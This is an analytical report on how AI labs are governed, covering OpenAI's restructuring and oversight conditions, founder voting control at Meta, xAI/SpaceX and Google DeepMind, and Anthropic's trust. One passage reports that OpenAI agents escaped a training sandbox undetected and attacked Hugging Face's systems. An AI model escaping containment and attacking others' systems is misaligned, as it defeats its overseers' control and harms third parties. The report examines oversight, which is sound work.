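Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, though neither approved it as such. Their conditions are largely the same. The company's mission must be identical to the foundation's. Most of its directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. It must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of an ordinary PBC. It must also provide, free of charge, the staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

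On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, without the balancing of interests usual in a public benefit corporation. This rule goes well beyond the default law, and because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation, it does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

The two states also secured a continuing role in overseeing OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission committee twice a year. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general's office can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant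 changes in its governance. Disputes under the California memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The conditions have some weaknesses. The notice period does not let an attorney general veto a proposal, so one who objects must sue to stop it, against a company with far more money for lawyers. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Voters elect both attorneys general, so oversight of OpenAI will depend partly on who wins those elections.

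Even so, the conditions give two officials specific promises to enforce and scheduled meetings at which to ask about them, which nothing in the 2023 structure did. Under that structure, if the directors stopped caring about the mission, only one official could act, and that official had no regular way to see what the organisation was doing.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation exercises most of its day-to-day power over the company through its board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 the board rebuilt it without him, under Kolter.

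The attorneys general insisted that the safety committee remain a committee of the foundation. It oversees safety in how OpenAI and its affiliates develop and release models, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. It can order safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of the company's board and committees, and receives whatever the company's directors receive. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the original plan, counted the committee's power and the mission-only rule as "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

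A resolution of September 15, 2024 sets out the committee's full powers, but OpenAI had not published it when the deal closed. OpenAI also does not routinely publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has objected. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over releases, but it has real authority only when it understands a model well enough to disagree with the people who built it. Kolter's right to attend meetings gives him the same access to information as the company's directors. But in 2023 the directors were badly informed because management controlled what reached them, and a right to see the same papers would not have fixed that.

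Having its own staff would help much more. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. A year later, critics of the deal published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which treats adequate staffing as one of California's conditions. The memorandum has no such clause. Its closest provision requires the company to lend the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, as judged by the foundation's board. The committee's members could use that provision to demand a team of engineers, and it would be revealing to know whether they have tried.

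The first serious public test came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a training sandbox undetected and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI had dissolved Preparedness, its team for assessing dangerous capabilities, shortly before. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. The critics see the incident as evidence that the committee does not work.

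That may be right, but it is hard to tell from outside. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, and a model that escapes during training has not reached that stage. Its general oversight does cover development, so it could have demanded better containment. The public cannot see whether it did, or whether it even knew how the sandbox worked.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

Nine of the foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Most of the foundation's board members are therefore judging their own performance when they judge that of the company's directors.

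The attorneys general knew this and asked for little. Delaware wanted the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who served only on its board. California's wording, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, but even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, satisfied it.

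The overlap in membership does make a fight between OpenAI's two boards unlikely. Mary Baker Eddy left Christian Science with two boards, each of which got its powers separately from her, and they ended up in court over which could remove the other. Directors who attend both sets of meetings at OpenAI also know far more about the business than the old nonprofit board did.

On safety questions, directors who sit on both boards have the same formal duty in each role, which is to consider only the mission. Their duties can conflict on other matters, such as lobbying, contracts for computing power, the pace of spending and the timing of a share offering, because they must put the mission first on the foundation's board but balance it against profit on the company's. Someone also has to decide whether a question is about safety, and nine of the eleven people who might decide have a commercial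 duty as well.

If an ordinary majority of the foundation's board can remove the company's directors, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four votes from people whose own seats or colleagues were at stake. Not For Private Gain concluded that the power to hire and fire would be effectively meaningless if the directors were loyal mainly to the company. Critics object more pointedly to the business interests of particular directors. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo, like Altman and Brockman, has equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California deal. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's partners. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but they are a reason to check the company's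 own judgement of who is independent.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, the end of OpenAI's for-profit status and Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

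On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She had earlier refused to end the case on timing grounds because Musk's version of events, which the jurors later rejected, would have put his claim within the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal.

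After deciding this, the jury never considered whether anyone had misused the charity. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him. OpenAI's lawyer and Musk both made claims that went well beyond the verdict. The lawyer told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", and Musk wrote that the only question was when the defendants had enriched themselves.

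Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win (Fortune, 2026), and appeals courts tend to defer to findings about what someone knew and when. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early December 2026.

Musk's loss shows that other donors could run out of time to object when an organisation drifts from its purpose. The drift usually happens in small steps, and each may look reversible or harmless when it happens. By the time the whole change is obvious, the deadline for objecting to the steps that mattered may have passed. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019 and took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023, and a donor who waited to see where this led risked missing the deadline.

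The case inadvertently brought some accountability. It put Altman, Sutskever, Murati and several former directors under oath and exposed Altman's outside investments, making more public than any board, foundation or regulator had.

### New directors and fewer executives

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Vince runs BNY, which holds securities for investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI is considering for as soon as 2027.

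Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked on AI safety for the US government, was appointed on September 9 to the foundation's board only, with a place on the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI systems may soon be able to carry out AI research themselves, which could speed up progress so much that people lose control of the results. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

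He wrote that he took the seat because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Critics saw the appointment as a public relations move a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It could serve both purposes. A company that wanted only a decorative appointment would be taking a chance on someone with this much expertise, who could damage his own reputation by staying silent, though he has only one of the board's eleven votes.

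Several senior executives left while the board was growing. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on The Verge's reporting, lists the year's departures, including Simo, who stepped down in July after a medical leave; the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser; and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Brockman took over product when Simo went on leave, and later almost the whole commercial side. He now runs the company day to day and reports only to Altman.

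Parekh regards this as ordinary tidying before a public offering, and it may be, but it affects accountability either way. In 2023 the board got its information from Murati and Sutskever, two powerful executives who distrusted Altman and who both left in 2024. The most powerful executive under Altman is now Greg Brockman, who resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. Directors who wanted a candid second opinion would have to ask less senior staff.

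### The five questions in 2023 and in late 2026

| Question | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the founder? | Four of the nonprofit's six directors could, and did | Five of the company's nine directors could. The foundation can replace those directors |
| Who chooses the successor? | The nonprofit's board, which named two interim chief executives in three days | The company's board, with Brockman the obvious internal candidate |
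| Who can change the rules? | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | The foundation must approve changes to the company's mission or its own control, and the attorneys general get notice |
| Who gets information independently of the founder? | Almost nobody. Directors relied on Altman and on people they happened to know | Somewhat more people. Kolter attends the company's board and the attorneys general question its executives, but management still supplies most of the facts |
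| Would staff and funders comply? | No. About 97 per cent of staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them | Nobody has tested this |

The board's power to dismiss Altman has changed less than the scale of the restructuring suggests. A director who wanted to dismiss him needed three allies in 2023 and would need four today. Altman received no equity in the recapitalisation, so he cannot vote out the board as a founder with a controlling stake could.

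### Firmer control or stronger founders?

The best argument that control is firmer is that people outside OpenAI can now enforce it. In 2023 the staff could undo the board's decision by threatening to leave, since nobody outside the organisation had any promise to enforce. Employees can still threaten to leave, but they cannot release OpenAI from its agreement with California. If Altman wanted to abolish the committee's power to halt a release, he would have to get past the foundation's board, two attorneys general and possibly a judge. In December 2024 he was on course to be free of the nonprofit altogether, but that did not happen.

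Those who think the founders are stronger can point out that Altman is back on both boards, while three of the four directors who voted him out are gone, as are the executives who informed them. Every remaining director knows how the attempt ended. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board did try to impose something in 2023, which partly answers him, but those events also show why a later board might not try again. The Class N shares may even help the founders, because they make it nearly impossible for an outsider such as Musk to replace directors who are comfortable with Altman.

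On the whole, the second view seems better supported on Altman's own position, and the first on a dangerous release. The published conditions cover models in some detail but hardly address the chief executive. None of them covers how to dismiss him, who would run the company immediately afterward, or what a major investor may offer the staff in the meantime. The old board failed on these points. The new board may well have private plans for them, but it has not disclosed any.

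The planned share offering makes this more urgent. In 2023 a pending sale of employees' shares gave them a reason to want Altman back quickly, and a listing would give them a much stronger one. If directors found serious grounds to dismiss him in the months before the listing, doing so would put at risk money that thousands of employees and investors were counting on. The board's position should improve somewhat afterwards. Employees could sell their shares without waiting for the company to arrange it, and securities law would force OpenAI to disclose its dealings with companies in which its directors have stakes. But the share price could fall within minutes of a dismissal, and directors would need the nerve to ignore it.

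## Founders with voting control, and founders under a parent company

Sam Altman has no controlling stake in OpenAI, so directors willing to face opposition from staff and investors could dismiss him. The founders who run Meta and xAI have enough votes to choose the directors. Google DeepMind's founders sold their company in 2014 and have since had to ask its owner for any independence they wanted.

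### How a tenth of the shares can carry most of the votes

Most companies give each share one vote. A company with supervoting shares has at least two classes of stock, and the founder's class usually carries ten votes a share while the public's carries one. Both classes normally receive the same dividends per share.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining 900, with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6 per cent, while owning a tenth of the equity. If each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, the founder keeps a majority as long as they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company. With ten votes a share, that is one-eleventh, or about 9.1 per cent.

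The founder in this example would lose majority control if the company raised money by selling just 150 new one-vote shares, because the founder would then have 1,000 of 2,050 votes, or 48.8 per cent. AI labs need to raise a great deal of money, so their founders have reason to want more than ten votes a share. A company can sell shares that carry no votes, give the founder's class the right to elect most of the directors, or create a share with a fixed percentage of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a share of this last kind, which would give Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the vote under the company's plan for a stock market listing.

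When early investors sell, the founder usually gains voting power. Supervoting shares typically turn into ordinary ones when sold, so the founder ends up with nearly all the remaining extra votes.

### Meta: outvoting everyone else

Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models. On April 1, 2026, he controlled 99.8 per cent of the shares that carry ten votes each and 60.8 per cent of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. His shares made up about 13.5 per cent of the total. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote them out.

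Other shareholders have repeatedly asked for one vote per share. In 2026 one of them, a pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management, proposed that Meta phase out the ten-vote shares within about seven years. By NorthStar's count, 88 per cent of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. The proposal could not pass without Zuckerberg's support. The share counts in Meta's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2026) imply that he held about 66 per cent of the votes represented at the May meeting, leaving about 34 per cent for all other shareholders combined. Shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).

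The treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund made the more modest request that Meta publish its voting results separately for each class of share. Zuckerberg would keep all his votes, but everyone could see how often he had overruled the other owners. Meta's board opposed the proposal as unnecessary. *Pre-declaration* (2026), by Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, also calls for this kind of disclosure.

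The board defends the share structure by arguing that it lets the company focus on the long term. It also points out that every director except Zuckerberg is independent, and that a lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, acts as a counterweight to him. Independent here means having no disqualifying ties to the company. These directors may well give Zuckerberg good advice, but they need his votes to stay on the board.

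Shareholders can still sue. Meta's shareholders did so over its handling of users' data, alleging that its directors had failed to oversee Zuckerberg and his former deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. The case settled in November 2025 for $190 million, which NorthStar describes as the second-largest settlement on record in a case of this kind.

### xAI: a mission that lasted about a year

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that xAI had to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and to publish a report. That is more than Delaware requires. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records showing that xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024. Musk was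 then in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's mission. The change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it in 2025.

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both purchases as deals between companies under common control, which means that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. In January Tesla, which he also runs, had put $2 billion into xAI. Tesla shareholders are suing him over that investment, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

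xAI therefore has a parent company, but this gives it no independent supervisor. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus from that month, gives Musk 84.4 per cent of the votes after the offering. That counts shares he could still buy with options, and without them the figure is about 83.5 per cent. His share of the equity is much smaller, about 42 per cent according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Roughly a fifth of all votes come from 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk will own outright only if he meets performance and other conditions. He can vote them already.

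SpaceX's charter also lets holders of its ten-vote shares elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, as long as one such share exists. Only those holders can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. Meta's board could at least vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but SpaceX's board has no power to dismiss Musk.

Musk would keep these rights even if he sold almost all his shares. On the prospectus's figures, other people own about 384 million ten-vote shares, or 2.9 per cent of the company. If they kept them, Musk could sell down to just over 3 per cent and still choose most of the directors. Ten-vote shares also keep their votes when they pass to family members, so his heirs could inherit control of the company and its AI lab, an example of Weber's hereditary succession.

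Outside shareholders have few ways to respond:

- To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder must own 3 per cent of it, which would cost about $52 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking.
- Shareholders' other claims must go to a Texas business court or to arbitration, and they may not join together in a class action.
- Anyone who wants to put most kinds of proposal to a vote must first solicit holders of 67 per cent of the voting power, which is impossible without soliciting Musk.

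In the letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large American pension funds and other investors, asked SpaceX to reconsider all of these provisions.

Listing made SpaceX disclose more. Its draft prospectus shows, for example, that xAI subsidiaries have agreed to pay about $20 billion to lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, whose chief executive, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. Investors can now learn about such deals but still have little power over them.

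### What happens when the co-founders leave

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within a day of each other in February 2026, and by then half of the founding team of twelve had gone (Wayt, *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*). Two co-founders remained in mid-March (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*), and both had reportedly left by the end of the month.

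Musk responded that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). His position in the company did not change. Only Musk had the power to act on the departures at xAI, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 a threat to leave led the board to reverse a decision within days.

The eleven exits were not necessarily all protests. Wayt notes that when Musk is unhappy with a project, he tends to fire people or make them miserable enough to quit, so some of the co-founders may have had little choice. Other labs were also offering very high pay. The Next Web attributes the exits to how Musk manages researchers, who have plenty of other options, and that is probably part of the explanation.

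Two younger labs have had a milder version of the same experience. Ilya Sutskever, who helped dismiss Altman in 2023, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross, the chief executive, left in June 2025 for Meta, which had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever replaced him. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and reportedly secured a board vote that outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. Her co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

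Murati and Sutskever both saw a staff revolt overturn a board. Murati's extra votes make it very hard for her own board to dismiss her, but they don't stop researchers from leaving. A founder with voting control can still lose followers, as Weber's prophets could, but this limits a company founder less because the founder keeps the computers and models and can hire replacements.

### Founders who resist routine

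The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) argued in *The Cult of the Founders* that Musk was doing badly at Twitter "because he is a cult leader trying to manage a church hierarchy". The comparison draws on Weber's account of religion, in which prophets inspire zealous followers and break rules, while priests write the rules down and run the organisation that outlives the prophet. Musk could get extraordinary effort from believers, but Twitter depended on advertisers, regulators and millions of users who were not believers and wanted predictable treatment.

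Farrell also thought this explained why so many other founders cheered Musk on. They had expected to change the world and found themselves managing a bureaucracy, with memos, personnel departments and employees who did not worship them. Musk seemed to be showing them a way back. Farrell called the theory "half-developed" and was not completely convinced of it. When he reposted it in 2024, in Programmable Mutter's *The cult of the founders*, he also predicted that Musk would be bad for the American government for the same reason.

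The theory fits xAI quite well. Musk dropped a yearly outside assessment, lost his co-founders and announced that he would start again from scratch. SpaceX is harder to explain. Musk has run it for more than two decades, and it launches rockets reliably for government customers, which takes a lot of routine. Perhaps he tolerates routine in engineering but resists it where it would limit him personally.

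The SpaceX charter suggests a further change to Weber's theory. Weber expected rules to eventually replace the prophet's personal authority, but supervoting shares let a founder use rules to keep it. Founders who dislike rules can still favor the ones that protect them, and Musk's lawyers have written very detailed rules to protect his position. Ibled argues in *‘Founder as Victim, Founder as God’* that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel imagine the founder as the enlightened leader of a future society. Someone who believes that would see no contradiction in using legal authority to make personal authority permanent.

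### The case for founder control and the objection to it

The best argument for founder control is that investor control may be worse. A lab that delays a dangerous model gives up revenue, and ordinary shareholders can replace directors who keep doing that. A founder with most of the votes can refuse to release the model without being removed. This should appeal to anyone who worries about the "amoral drift" of companies under market pressure. A founder who started a lab out of concern about AI may also care more about safety than a pension fund's managers do.

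However, supervoting shares protect whatever the founder wants at the time, even if the founder has changed their mind. When xAI dropped its public mission, investors did not force the decision on Musk. He controlled the company, so it could hardly have made the change without his agreement. Voting control helps a founder resist reckless shareholders, but it also lets a reckless founder resist careful ones, so outsiders have to judge in advance whether the founder is likely to be reckless.

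A founder can also deteriorate, become distracted or die. SpaceX tells investors that it depends heavily on Musk, that he does not work there full time and that finding a successor could be slow and uncertain. Directors of an ordinary company could prepare a replacement and, if necessary, install one. SpaceX's directors can also prepare a replacement, but they need Musk's agreement to install one while he holds most of the ten-vote shares.

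Founder control therefore seems to be a bet on one person rather than a safeguard for a mission. It may be a good bet if the founder is unusually trustworthy and the investors are unusually impatient.

### Do founder-controlled companies do better?

Founders' bargaining power has grown. American companies with more than one class of share made up about 10 per cent of all new listings between 1980 and 2025, but 41 per cent in 2025 alone (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share.

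Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, also measured how the shares did over the three years after their first day of trading:

| Companies listing in 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Against the market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, two or more classes | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
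| Other, two or more classes | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

"Similar companies" here means companies of about the same market value and the same ratio of book value to market value. Measured against similar companies, technology companies with several share classes did 21 points better than those with one. Outside technology, the gap was under 2 points.

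These figures make it hard to claim that supervoting shares usually ruin investors, but they don't show that founder control causes good results. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes, just as Wasserman's start-up founders kept or lost control partly according to what investors would accept. A few enormous successes can also raise the average of 309 companies a lot. And buyers know about the share classes, so if they pay less because the founder is unaccountable, the shares can still earn a good return from that lower price.

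Three years is also too short to reveal the main problem, that a founder who is the right leader for a young company may be the wrong one later. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared companies with and without supervoting shares as they aged. Those with supervoting shares started out with higher valuations, on average, but the advantage faded in the years after listing. Kim and Michaely, in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, similarly found that older companies with supervoting shares traded at a discount and ran less efficiently than their counterparts. Meta's board can fairly cite studies in which such companies do well, since the results depend on how old the companies are when studied.

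### When should the extra votes expire?

If the benefits fade, the obvious remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set date or event. The Council of Institutional Investors wants them to end within seven years of listing unless the holders of each class vote to keep them. Other proposals allow up to fifteen years, according to National Law Review. SpaceX has no end date for its ten-vote shares, which become ordinary shares only when a holder sells them or transfers them to someone outside the permitted group.

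A sunset clause that ends a founder's voting control on a fixed date is simple and hard to evade, and it gives the founder several years to prove that the company should keep the arrangement. But the date may fall at a bad time, and a founder who is about to lose control may take risks or sell the company first. A sunset that takes effect when the founder dies, leaves or sells most of their shares avoids these problems and prevents heirs from inheriting control, but it leaves control with a founder who stays and performs badly.

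A seven-year limit may also be too long for AI labs. If Christiano's estimate of the risk over the next three years is even roughly right, a lab that listed in 2026 could make its most dangerous decisions long before a sunset in 2033. After the sunset, voting control would pass to ordinary shareholders, who have no duty to protect the public. Sunsets are a sensible protection for investors, and ending a founder's extra votes when they leave is worthwhile at any lab, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a reckless release next year.

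### Google DeepMind: founders who had to ask

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. They were giving up control of a technology they considered dangerous, so as part of the deal they got Google to promise to set up an ethics board. Google never published the board's membership. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met only once, in 2015.

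The founders then tried to get legal independence from inside the company. According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, they negotiated for years and considered, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. The New York Times describes an earlier attempt to break away in 2017. Google responded with higher pay and more stock for the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

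Google could settle the matter this way because it owned all of DeepMind and paid for its research. The founders' strongest leverage was the threat to leave with their researchers, and Google could make staying more attractive. Once the founders had sold their shares, they could rely on Google's promises only as long as Google wanted to keep them, unless a contract let someone else enforce them.

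The same weakness appeared on a smaller scale at DeepMind, which had appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would take over the health team.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He had lost the argument over independence but gained a much bigger organisation, which suggests that his personal authority with Google's leaders remained high. However, he now exercises that authority through a job they can take away. They already managed one founder's exit without a crisis when Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in 2019, moved to a post at Google and left the company in 2022.

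It is clearer at Google DeepMind than at xAI who can remove the founder and who chooses the successor. Google DeepMind's parent company does both, controls the budget and can get information without relying on Hassabis. This makes Hassabis accountable, but to a business that competes to release AI products, and the ethics board that might have represented anyone else no longer exists.

The chain also ends with founders, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who started Google, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, which has ten-vote shares too. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but can still replace Alphabet's directors, who oversee the people Hassabis reports to.

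## Dividing power between a trust and the founders: Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a mission body chooses most of the directors, as at OpenAI, and the founders hold votes that investors cannot outweigh, as at Meta. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now president. The mission body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), created in 2023. The founders got their special votes only when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026.

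### Why Anthropic created a trust

In announcing the trust, Anthropic justified it by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction to people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the public cannot, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than almost any earlier technology. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but only stockholders could hold its directors to account for ignoring the public. It wanted the trust to be a stockholder with power over directors and no financial interest in the share price.

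The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which elects some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, is the main account of how the trust works. Morley teaches at Yale Law School, and the other two are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three advised Anthropic on the design, so they know it well but are not neutral. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, by 2027. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its technology affects more people.

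There are five trustees, and none may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
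- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and nobody outside the group has a vote. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way a hospital's directors replace themselves. The short terms let trustees drop a weak colleague when the term ends, without dismissing anyone. Before they appoint a new trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei can therefore influence the choice of trustees, who elect the directors who can dismiss him.

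The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose matches Anthropic's own: the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. If a charity's trustees abandon its purpose, the state attorney general can sue them. For this trust, Morley and colleagues say the company can sue, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic became reckless, the right to sue would belong to the company and those stockholders, who might have no objection to the trustees' inaction.

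The trustees have better access to information than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably needed for their purpose, and the company must notify them before it takes certain major steps. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid effort disproportionate to the benefit. The trustees also have other jobs, and the right to request information helps them only if they know what to ask about.

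### Five weeks with a majority

The trust has been slow to use its main power. An earlier version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 and was due to elect its first director in 2023. The first director the trust chose, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in early 2026. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That gave it four seats on a board that had grown to seven, about a year ahead of the deadline.

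Kreps resigned on May 22, so the majority lasted less than six weeks. The seat was still empty on October 7, when the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board was then evenly split between three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote on ordinary business in the months when Anthropic was preparing its listing.

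The vacancy may have an innocent explanation. The trust has to find people who understand a very large company, have no conflicting business interests and are willing to serve, and loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. The trustees could also fill the seat quickly if a dispute arose, but someone chosen then would know little about the company and might not want to get involved. The right to elect a majority is much more useful when those directors are already on the board and familiar with the company.

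The trustees have changed too, and by October 2026 only Shah remained from the original five. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. The fifth seat was empty, according to Lichtenberg. Christiano, the only specialist in AI alignment among the original trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

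Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the listing documents, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That seems right, and it has a drawback. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board has effective authority only when it understands the decision, and trustees with little technical background will have to rely on Anthropic's researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous. But Bernanke's reputation doesn't depend on Anthropic, and he has made unpopular decisions under pressure. Trustees like him may be better at confronting a chief executive than at judging when to do so. The trust would be stronger with one or two trustees who could do both, or with its own technical staff.

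### Five kinds of share

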